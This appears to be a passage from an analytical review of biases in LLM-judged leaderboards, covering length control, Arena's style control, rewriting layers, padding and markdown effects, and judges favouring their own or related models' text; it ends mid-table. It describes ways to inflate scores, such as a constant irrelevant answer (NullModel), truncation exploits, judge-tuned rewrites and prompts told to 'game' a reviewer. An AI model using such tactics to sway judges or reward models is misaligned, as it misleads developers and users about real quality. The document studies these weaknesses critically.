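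The remedy is regularisation, which penalises large values of φ during fitting. The model term then accounts for as much of a poor record as it can, and the length term accounts for the rest. The truncated entry's corrected score fell to 12.2%, and the scores of ordinary entries barely changed.

Nobody would have gained by submitting these answers, since every unaltered version of GPT-4 in the paper has a corrected win rate of at least 30%. The remedy also makes the positivity problem worse. When the data don't show how much of a gain comes from the model and how much from length, the penalty shifts more of the credit to the model. A layer that pads all its answers by a similar amount may therefore keep more of its length advantage than one that pads them unevenly.

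*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang et al., 2024) introduces NullModel, which gives the same irrelevant answer to every instruction. Its win rate was 86.5% with length control and 76.9% without it.

Members of the AlpacaEval community had proposed two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for instructions where the entry's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for instructions where it is shorter. The length-normalised win rate is the raw win rate divided by a function of the average length difference. Dubois and colleagues tried several such functions and kept the one that performed best.

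| Measure | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced measure fails badly against truncation because a tiny group of answers can count for half the score. If 4% of an entry's answers are longer than the baseline's and win 90% of the time, while the other 96% are fragments that never win, the raw win rate is 3.6% and the balanced one is 45%. The measure is also weak when a layer lengthens every answer, because few or no answers may then be shorter than the baseline's.

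Length normalisation did surprisingly well and was more robust to truncation than the regression. Dubois and colleagues still preferred the regression, partly because its output is a proper win rate, whereas the normalised scores of two opponents need not add up to 100.

Researchers still use the regression. *SP^2DPO*, a 2026 paper on preference training, reports the official length-controlled figure next to the raw one. Arena-Hard-v2 includes a length feature in its own statistical model. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a small Qwen model scores 20.4 on that benchmark's hard prompts without the feature and 17.3 with it, based on the same answers and judge verdicts.

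### Arena's style control

In principle, extending the method to formatting is easy, because a regression can have more than one style term. LMSYS did this for human votes in 2024, with four features: the number of tokens in an answer and its numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature, LMSYS computes

(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

and then standardises the result. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

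The four values, Z, then enter the Bradley-Terry model beside the strengths β of the two competitors:

P(A beats B) = logistic( β_A − β_B + γ · Z )

The γ coefficients are the estimated effects of style, and the β values give the style-controlled ranking. The coefficient for length was 0.249, so if two models are equally strong and one gives an answer one standard deviation longer on this scale, the longer answer should win about 56% of the time. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold type were between 0.019 and 0.031, which would each change the win rate by less than one percentage point. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the formatting coefficients rose to between 0.044 and 0.111, presumably because longer answers also tend to contain more formatting.

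AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for every entry, whereas Arena estimates one set of style effects from all votes. Pooling reduces the positivity problem because, even if one model's answers are always long, votes on other models supply the missing variation. But it requires assuming that an extra hundred words help every model equally, so a model that pads its answers gets the same deduction as one that uses the extra words to explain.

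Some models moved a long way in 2024, as the ranks in this table show.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length has by far the largest coefficient, but controlling for markdown moved Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini further than controlling for length did. A feature that matters little on average can still matter a lot for a model that uses it unusually often or rarely. Correcting for length alone is therefore a weak check on a layer that mainly adds headings and lists.

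LMSYS cautions that the coefficients may not reflect causal effects, because the analysis is observational and something unmeasured may make an answer both longer and better. In its example, a step-by-step explanation for a reasoning question adds length and may also produce the right result. LMSYS planned randomised trials to address this.

### Style control since 2025

*RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a separate voting project that borrows Arena's method, notes that Arena has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025. The project re-estimated the length coefficient from two rounds of its own votes and got 0.169 and 0.394. Both 95% intervals include Arena's 0.249, but the first round's interval also includes zero, so a small board may not have enough votes to correct for length precisely.

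*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which Arena published under its previous name, LMArena, added the number of emoji and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to the list of features. These features are relevant to layers such as Aligner, which often make an answer warmer. Arena concedes that the earlier difficulty remains, because a positive tone may go together with a better answer.

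In August 2025 Arena went back to an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking for its search leaderboard, after finding that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on chat answers. A correction fitted to chat may therefore be wrong for a layer that adds citations or search results.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard that ranks models by human votes. In its data, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the one it was compared with won 20% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale AI controls for token count, the amount of Markdown and loading time. With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

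Surprisingly, users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they subconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of more thorough thinking. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh. A rewriting layer also adds delay, so on a live leaderboard it might gain from the wait as well as from the edit. The delay can't influence a judge model that reads stored text.

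Scale AI's results for OpenAI's o3 are more relevant to automatic boards. The o3 service often returned answers without Markdown, and Scale AI showed them unchanged. Controlling for Markdown alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. A layer that only formatted o3's answers would probably have raised the model's uncorrected rank too.

### Whether corrected rankings track ability better

A corrected ranking can look more plausible without being more accurate. Compar:IA, a French government site where people vote on pairs of answers, has style control on by default. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) recorded the site's live ranking on July 27, 2026 with the control off and on. Switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Most readers would find the style-controlled ranking easier to believe, but only because they already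 expect GPT-5.3 to be good.

Zilinskas and colleagues used 127,092 French votes on 116 models to calculate three rankings: one uncorrected, one corrected for formatting, and one corrected for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. The full correction moved 36 models by ten places or more. They then compared each ranking with benchmarks that don't use votes.

On the broadest of these benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation across 38 models was 0.72 for the uncorrected ranking, 0.70 with the formatting correction and 0.64 with the full correction. The formatting correction lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks that had enough models in common. Each of these differences could be due to chance, but they slightly favor the uncorrected ranking, and there is no sign in the data that correcting for style brings a ranking closer to ability.

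Zilinskas and colleagues offer two explanations for the link between presentation and votes. Formatting may sway voters regardless of content, in which case style control removes a bias. Alternatively, better models may also organise their answers better, in which case style control removes part of their real advantage. As both explanations predict, models that use more bold type, lists and headers tend to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60 before style control and 0.46 after it.

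Their estimates also depend on which other features are in the regression. A one-standard-deviation difference in bold type was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when bold was the only style feature, 19% when they added the other formatting features, and 11% in the full model. A developer who wanted to show that a layer's gain survives style control could easily find a favourable specification.

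The size of the effect also varies with the length of the conversation. In a model that included only formatting features, bold type was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, and 7% higher odds when they voted after several. Users chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways. Still, AlpacaEval's instructions are all single requests, the setting in which formatting seems to matter most.

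Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which is good advice for layered systems in particular. Aligner seemed to help Claude 3 Opus more on the raw measure and GPT-4 Turbo more on the adjusted one, so either ranking alone would be misleading.

Style corrections adjust only for features that someone has measured. In the full French model, vocabulary variety, the share of different words in a moving window of 50 words, had the strongest positive association with winning. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 17% higher odds of winning, compared with 11% for bold type and 8% for length. Arena's four standard features don't include vocabulary, which a rewriting model changes whenever it rephrases a sentence. In *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026), style control barely reduced the points that answers had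 gained through rewriting tuned to a particular judge.

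## Experiments that change style and keep the content

The corrections used by AlpacaEval and Arena estimate the effect of style from answers that also differ in content. An experimenter can instead edit one stylistic feature of an answer and ask the judge again, but this isolates the effect of style only if the edit leaves the content unchanged. A language model usually does the editing, under instructions to preserve the content, and researchers don't always check closely whether it did.

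### When extra length helps

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges reward length mainly because longer answers contain more information. They split the quality that a judge sees in an answer z to an instruction x into two parts:

quality(z | x) ∝ desirability(z | x) + information mass(z | x)

Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer, regardless of its length. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

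One experiment tested the effect of desirability by having GPT-4 Turbo answer in eight altered ways while keeping the entropy about the same. The same model then judged these answers against its ordinary ones. Biased, inconsistent, illogical and toxic answers won far less than half the time, as did answers full of broad, unrelated detail. Answers written to be relevant or logical won more than half the time. An ordinary answer pasted three times in a row also won less than half the time, so extra words alone did not raise the win rate with this judge.

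One experiment varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. The raw win rate was 16.0% for the concise answers and 65.8% for the detailed ones.

These results show that both parts matter. Hu and colleagues assume that the parts add up as in the formula, but the results don't show this. Entropy is also a poor measure of useful information, because an invented detail can raise it as much as a true one.

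Hu and colleagues' length-matched benchmark, AdapAlpaca, is more useful for judging added layers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five new sets of baseline answers, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000 words, and each tested answer is compared with a baseline answer from its own length band. Hu and colleagues used the benchmark to test a "Quality Enhancement" prompt, which asks for a richly detailed, relevant and logical response. 25 technology professionals and researchers also voted on the same comparisons. All figures are percentages.

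| GPT-4 Turbo's answers | Raw: judge | Raw: people | Length-controlled | Length-matched: judge | Length-matched: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0 | 10.8 | 35.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 65.8 | 61.6 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Quality Enhancement | 70.2 | 66.7 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

The prompt scored 20 points above the baseline's 50% on the raw measure, 8 points above it with matched lengths, and no higher with AlpacaEval's length correction. Hu and colleagues conclude that the correction is unreliable because it disagrees with people's raw votes. That test is unfair because raw votes include the effect of length, which the correction is meant to remove. The gap of nearly ten points between the corrected figure and people's length-matched votes is a better reason to doubt the correction. But the matched comparison may overstate the prompt's benefit, because a baseline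 answer written to reach a word count can contain padding.

Hu and colleagues also compared their five new baseline sets with the original baseline, whose answers average 364 words. The only instruction they gave GPT-4 Turbo for the new sets was a word range.

| Requested words | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
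| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

A prompt that asked for 600 to 800 words, without mentioning relevance or logic, earned a slightly higher raw win rate than the Quality Enhancement prompt. A rewriting layer that only brought answers to that length might therefore do as well on the raw measure as one designed to improve them. The drop in win rate in the last row suggests that the judge eventually penalises length, or that GPT-4 Turbo could not add more useful content.

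### Padding and newer judges

Judges released since then vary widely in how they treat padding. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs, each containing an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should declare a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

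Soumik also made 25 pairs by cutting one answer short, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 therefore rewarded length when it completed an answer, but not when it merely expanded one. The paper warrants some caution because one of its listed claims, that every judge preferred the shorter answer in the expansion test, contradicts its own results.

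*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a similar spread between judges when a fixed string of harmless filler is added to answers. The bias towards padded answers was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and roughly 0.13 for MiniMax's much stronger models. By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 of its judges on MT-Bench, but it used one judging rubric and one measure of length difference, and it warns against generalising. The three scores are not on a common scale, so they don't show that the bias has disappeared.

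Length also affects the reward models that best-of-many systems use to score drafts and pick one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. A language model rewrote correct solutions to be two to three times longer with the same final answer. One older reward model, DeBERTa, then scored the correct solution above an incorrect one 84% of the time, up from 50%. The other four did worse, and one fell from 81% to 56%. A developer who uses a reward model to pick drafts may therefore be adding a preference for long answers or for short ones.

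### Markdown against plain prose

Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's experiment. Fifty pairs had the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and Soumik averaged the results over both orders to remove any effect of position.

| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
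| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

If a judge never declares a tie, a score of +0.76 means it chose markdown 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers but strongly preferred formatted ones, so a layer that added headings and cut words could gain from both changes.

Judges may prefer markdown because it is easier to read. To test this, two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik says this confirms a bias instead of a real readability advantage, but the sample is too small to confirm that. With 60 judgments, the true figure could plausibly lie between 45% and 70%. The result suggests that the most extreme judges value markdown more than readers do, but it doesn't rule out some benefit to readers.

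Much larger samples of human votes suggest a modest benefit. In the French arena data, Zilinskas and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in lists was associated with 6.6% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for other formatting. The figure was about 10% for headers and 4% for emoji, and code blocks had no detectable association. They found little sign that the features reinforce one another. These are only correlations, but the emoji figure is the best available estimate for emoji on their own.

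The size of a formatting effect also depends on the text it is applied to. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test in which judges chose between a correct answer and the same answer with a bullet mark in front, and the style score varied with the length of the answer. An effect measured on one-line answers may therefore be a poor guide to the effect on AlpacaEval, where answers are several paragraphs long.

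### Confident, flattering and emotional answers

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested how tone affects a judge's preferences on MT-Bench. They recorded which of two answers the judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer, and asked the judge again. They told o3-mini not to change any facts or figures and to leave errors in place. One rewrite made the answer more assertive, another denser and more complex, and a third exceptionally polite and accommodating. The table shows how often the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

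| Judge | Assertive | Complex | Flattering | Average when grading separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 33.3% | 31.0% | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 42.5% | 39.0% | 32.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.0% | 35.5% | 37.5% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.5% | 35.2% | 36.0% | 8.9% |

The three rewrites aimed at very different tones but had almost the same effect on average. Judges may like confidence, complexity and flattery equally. They may instead like o3-mini's prose, or any competent rewrite of a losing answer may win about a third of the time. Tripathi and colleagues did not include a placebo rewrite by o3-mini, which would have separated these explanations.

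Another experiment used a stricter check on content. Each of its 400 prompts contained three formatting rules, such as a set number of paragraphs, and a program could verify whether an answer followed them. Judges were told to assess only whether answers followed these rules. When the tone was unchanged, they reliably chose the compliant answer. When an answer that broke one or two rules sounded assertive, their accuracy fell sharply in pairwise comparisons but hardly changed when they graded each answer separately.

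Tripathi and colleagues therefore recommend grading each answer separately for tasks such as following instructions. However, these grades are hard to inflate partly because they are coarse, so they may also miss small improvements. On answers of equal quality, the judges gave identical grades in 85% to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons.

They then tested assertive rewriting as an added layer on a small leaderboard. They ranked MT-Bench's models by pairwise verdicts, rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models and ranked all the models again. With Llama 3.3-70B as judge, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B all rose considerably. The rewriting model probably wrote better than Alpaca or LLaMA, so it may have repaired awkward sentences as well as adding confidence, although they had told it not to correct anything. Either way, readers of the new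 ranking would have thought that the three models had improved.

An emotional tone can have the opposite effect. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. These models could become popular as judges because they cost about a thirty-seventh as much as 2026 language models. The study used pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions, with one answer clearer than the other. Rewriting the clearer answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

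An angry solution to a mathematics problem is arguably a worse answer, so it can reasonably score somewhat lower. But a judge that prefers the less clear answer more than half the time gives tone too much weight. If a layer such as Aligner added warmth, it could therefore raise scores on messages from lonely users and lower them on homework questions.

Lukassen and colleagues also corrected for chance, which many earlier studies did not do. A judge may change its verdict when it merely receives the same prompt twice. They therefore sent each original prompt twice and calculated

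excess = (share of verdicts changed by the edit) − (share changed by repetition)

A judge counts as biased only if the lower end of the 95% interval for this excess is above five percentage points. By this standard, every decision model was biased in at least three of twelve tests. The 2026 language models in the study, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were less biased than the decision models. Both kinds of judge had trouble with the same prompts.

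### Rewriting whole answers for clarity

A real rewriting layer changes many features at once. Yang and colleagues mainly study edits tuned to a particular judge, but they included ordinary rewriting for comparison. The instruction was to make an answer "clearer and more helpful" without changing its meaning or adding factual claims. Better phrasing, better flow and "local explanations" were allowed.

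In one setup, the rewriter edited each answer once. In the other, it made 25 attempts at each answer, starting each attempt from one of the three best-scoring versions so far. The table shows the average gain over the original answer, using the highest score any version received in the second setup.

| Benchmark and question type | Graded 1–9: one rewrite | Graded 1–9: best of 25 | Pairwise: one rewrite | Pairwise: best of 25 |
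|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, objective | +1.38 | +1.86 | +0.44 | +0.63 |
| AlpacaEval, subjective | +0.90 | +1.09 | +0.35 | +0.56 |
| Arena-Hard, objective | +2.17 | +3.02 | +0.90 | +1.33 |
| Arena-Hard, subjective | +1.25 | +1.66 | +0.69 | +1.03 |

In AlpacaEval's pairwise test, a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, so a gain of 0.44 equals a 22-point gain in win rate. That is about four times the largest raw gain of any Aligner entry, though the two aren't directly comparable because Yang and colleagues used different judges and a different opponent. Arena-Hard's pairwise scale runs from −2 to +2, so its gains look larger than they would on AlpacaEval's scale.

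Grading answers separately offered no protection here, since a single rewrite raised the grade by at least one point for 55% to 70% of answers, depending on the benchmark and question type. This limits how widely the advice from Tripathi and colleagues applies. Their judges seldom changed their grades after a change of tone, and the difference may be that a nine-point scale and a rewrite aimed at clarity give the judge more to respond to.

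Gains were larger on objective questions, which have a definite factual answer, than on subjective ones. Yang and colleagues take the gains on objective questions as proof that style biases judgments of correctness, but their data also fit other causes. An added explanation can make a correct solution more convincing for good reasons, and the rewriter may have fixed some mistakes. Corrections are less likely to explain much of the gain, because the helper model that made the edits, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, is smaller and older than GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote the original answers for the graded tests.

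### Why the best of many attempts looks too good

The one-rewrite figures are better evidence than the best-of-25 figures, because chance inflates the highest of 25 grades. If the judge is noisy, that grade will show a gain even when the rewriting does nothing. The same inflation occurs when a developer tries many rewriting prompts and keeps the one with the highest grade.

This may explain much of the paper's most striking result. Yang and colleagues applied repeated rewriting to a benchmark of automated paper reviewing and again kept the best score.

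| Judge | Original score | Standard deviation | Best score after rewriting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 0.66 | 6.59 | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 0.97 | 6.84 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 0.19 | 6.37 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.90 | 0.07 | 8.17 | 0.27 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 0.09 | 7.53 | 0.10 |

The two judges with the most variable scores gained by far the most. For every judge except Llama, the gain is at most about two standard deviations. Picking the highest-scoring of 25 equally good versions would produce a gain of about that size if the standard deviation measured the judge's random error. Yang and colleagues don't say whether it measures that or differences between documents, so random error is only a possible explanation. Llama and o3-mini also started closer to the top of the scale, so their scores had less room to rise. It is unclear what the rewriter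 edited, because Yang and colleagues refer to papers in the main text and to reviews in the appendix.

The same caution applies to any developer who tests a layer by scoring several rewrites of each answer and submitting the best ones. Scoring the chosen versions again with new judge calls would show how much of the gain remains.

### Did the rewriting keep the meaning?

Yang and colleagues checked whether rewriting preserved content by converting the original and rewritten answers into vectors and measuring how closely they aligned, with 1 for a perfect match. On AlpacaEval, the average similarity was 0.93 after one rewrite and 0.91 after repeated rewriting. On Arena-Hard, it was 0.87 and 0.80. Answers tuned to a judge averaged 0.91, so they stayed closer to their originals than the ordinary repeated rewrites on Arena-Hard did.

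High similarity is weak evidence that content is unchanged. If a rewriter changed "about 95 °C" to "about 85 °C" in the Mont Blanc answer, the similarity would probably remain high because nearly every word would stay the same, but a wrong answer would have become right. Checking the answers against known correct ones before and after rewriting would have caught such changes.

GPT-5 also rated whether edits preserved meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1, but only for the separate style edits. Such ratings can be loose. Adding an irrelevant fact scored 0.95, and appending an invented book citation scored 0.72, even though a false source changes the substance.

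The gains could be legitimate even if the meaning stayed the same. A reader who can follow an explanation the first time has received a better answer, which matters if the leaderboard is meant to predict what people like. But the experiment did not measure whether readers found the rewritten answers clearer, so the size of the real benefit is unknown.

### Cosmetic edits to research papers

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) accounted for chance better. It used 984 papers submitted to a reviewing system for language-technology conferences, about a third of which were rejected. In each of ten rounds, Qwen3.6-35B reviewed every paper and proposed an edit in response to its own review.

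In the "constrained" setting, the researchers prompted the editor to raise the review score but forbade new ideas, false statements and any change in a paragraph's meaning. The editor had to choose one type of edit per round from a fixed list, such as copy-editing, clarification or restructuring. A looser "adversarial" setting let it invent experiments and results. The researchers compared the score after the tenth round with the original score, instead of picking the best round. They also had Qwen score the unedited papers again.

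| Setting | Score rose | No change | Score fell | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27.1% | 44.7% | 28.2% | −0.03 |
| Default prompt | 30.6% | 44.1% | 25.3% | 0.07 |
| Constrained | 36.0% | 41.7% | 22.4% | 0.20 |
| Adversarial | 35.6% | 35.9% | 28.5% | 0.10 |

The effect size d is the average change divided by a standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. The constrained edits had a clear effect (p < 0.001), with d = 0.32 for rejected papers and 0.13 for accepted ones. The abstract reports that scores rose for 36% of papers, but the first row shows that they also rose for 27% of unedited papers. When Qwen reviewed the same papers three times with the same prompt, at least one score differed for 79% of them.

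The gain was smaller when the editor was allowed to fabricate results than when it was forbidden to change the content, perhaps because invented experiments made papers inconsistent or because Qwen mostly declined to invent evidence. The default prompt included an instruction to "game" the review and, as printed, a ban on changing the core meaning, but its effect did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. The result for the constrained setting may therefore depend on details of the prompt.

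Hatzel and colleagues used a second call to Qwen to check that each edit was of an allowed type and that the text to be replaced was in the paper. Passing both checks doesn't guarantee that an edit kept the meaning the same. No human reviewed the edited papers, and no other model scored them, so the edits may have improved only Qwen's scores.

Whether this counts as gaming depends on why the clarifications raised the score. Qwen's reviewing prompt covered soundness and overall merit but did not list clear writing as a criterion. But a clearer description can show that a method was sound all along, and a human reviewer might raise the score for the same reason. Hatzel and colleagues leave the question open.

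The effect is far smaller than in the chatbot experiment, probably because the edits were much lighter. The editor made at most one targeted change per round to a conference paper thousands of words long, while a rewriting layer for chat answers can replace every sentence, so chat leaderboards are more exposed to this kind of edit.

### What different judges reward

Yang and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the change in an answer's score from changes in 18 style features, to find out which features each judge rewards. Longer answers and more italics went with higher scores for all the judges they tested. Other preferences conflicted. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B rewarded special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 penalised them. Many of the edits changed several features together, so the individual coefficients are less certain than the overall finding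 that the judges' preferences differ.

The researchers also tested answers tuned to one judge on the others, and most of the gains did not carry over. DeepSeek-R1 was the easiest judge to sway with answers tuned to another model. Gains from answers tuned to Qwen3-235B carried over unusually well, perhaps because other developers have trained their models on Qwen's output.

A layer tuned to one judge may therefore lose much of its advantage when a leaderboard switches judges or samples from a panel, as Artificial Analysis does. Those measures are less effective against a layer that lengthens answers or makes them easier to follow, since several judges reward the same changes. Soumik's results suggest that the choice of panel matters too. Three of the five judges had a markdown bias of about 0.7, so averaging the verdicts of those three would not remove the bias.

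## Whether judges favour text rewritten by a model like themselves

A rewriting layer is a language model and may be closely related to the judge, as when GPT-4 judged its own revisions in the self-critique test. The layer could then raise scores just by making answers sound more like the judge's writing.

Three different preferences could lead to that gain.

- Shared taste. Judges from many developers may like the same model-written prose.
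- Self-preference. A judge may favour text from exactly the same model, beyond what the text's quality explains.
- Family preference. A judge may favour text from related models, such as a smaller version from the same developer.

A gain from taste shared by all judges would remain whichever model was the judge. A gain from self-preference would disappear with any other judge. A gain from family preference would remain if the new judge were a sibling model, but not if it were another developer's model.

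### A shared taste for model-written text

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models wrote the model versions and also made the choices, seeing each pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants also chose, without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often people and models picked the model-written version.

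| Text | By GPT-4: people | By GPT-4: models | By GPT-3.5: people | By GPT-3.5: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The result for product descriptions is the most convincing. The models wrote from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description, so both versions should contain much the same facts. All five models chose GPT-4's version 77% to 95% of the time, although people usually preferred the human one.

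The other two rows are weaker evidence. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so some of the models' preference for them may reflect real quality. The film summaries may differ in content, because the models wrote them from only a title and a year. Only six people judged each type of text, too few to be sure of the smaller gaps.

AlpacaEval compares one model's text with another's, so a general preference for model-written prose favours neither side. For added layers, it matters more that the judges much preferred some models' prose to others'. GPT-4's product descriptions did 23 points better than GPT-3.5's when models chose, but only 7 points better when people did. A layer that rewrote a weak model's answers in GPT-4's prose could therefore raise their scores with many model judges by more than human readers would think they deserved.

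### Looking for an own-model premium

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed 21,828 valid trials from these experiments to find out whether models liked their own text more than other models did. For each type of text, the results form a five-by-five table of writers and choosers. Each cell y_ij is the share of trials in which chooser j picked writer i's text over the human text. The two-way model is

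y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ·[i = j] + e_ij

Here μ is the overall level, a_i is how attractive writer i's text is to every chooser, b_j is how much chooser j favours model-written text in general, and e_ij is noise. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the own-model premium, the extra preference a model shows for its own text.

Every writer and every chooser appears once on the table's diagonal and four times off it. The a and b terms therefore cancel, and the premium γ is the average of the five diagonal cells minus the average of the other twenty. For products, that is 0.788 − 0.775 = 0.013. The premium was −0.010 for abstracts and 0.054 for films. Pooled across all three, it was 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046.

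A premium of zero is therefore consistent with the data. The judge that chose a writer's text most often was the writer's own model in only 4 of 15 cases, and chance alone would give 3. Żatuchin also found no sign of a family preference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but this is weak evidence because they were the only two models from the same developer.

The pooled analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of five points, but only an 80% chance of detecting one of 3.4 points, and less for smaller ones. Aligner's largest length-corrected gain was 3.3 points. The two scales aren't the same, but the analysis could have missed an effect big enough to matter on a leaderboard.

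Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and declares this as a competing interest, though the counts are public. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. One of them is the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote AlpacaEval's baseline answers. If a GPT-4 Turbo judge favours its own text, the baseline benefits in every comparison, and a layer that imitates GPT-4 Turbo would mainly cancel that advantage.

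### Keeping the answer and changing the judge

Stronger evidence of self-preference comes from newer models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. The researchers compared the ranks that different judges gave to the same answer:

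bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

A positive number means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Answer quality cancels out because every judge ranks the same text. The average bias was 1.22 places out of a possible seven, and all eight models favoured their own answers.

| Judge | Own answer beat a rival's | Bias in places |
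|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | +2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | +0.32 |

The middle column shows why a judge's win rate for its own answers is a poor measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers above its rivals', but its answers also had the best average rank across the panel. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower win rate but three times Claude's bias. Artificial Analysis uses both models on its panel for GDPval-AA, so self-preference is a concern for current leaderboards.

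Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, by 0.09 places, so they must be responding to something in the answers rather than to the model's name. Self-preference of this size isn't universal. Żatuchin cites Jinming Yang and colleagues, who tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the other text.

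Ansari and colleagues also found that judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each model's verdicts on its own answers, so the researchers say they can't separate family preference from self-preference. But if judges favoured only their own answers, including their siblings' verdicts would have roughly halved the figure. It stayed about the same, which suggests that siblings favour each other's answers nearly as much as their own.

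*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) isolated the family effect by never letting a judge score its own output. Four families of open models judged answers to 194 prompts, about a third of them from AlpacaEval. For each family, the researchers compared the support its answers got from the related judge with the average from the other three judges.

| Family | Support from related judge | Support from other judges |
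|---|---|---|
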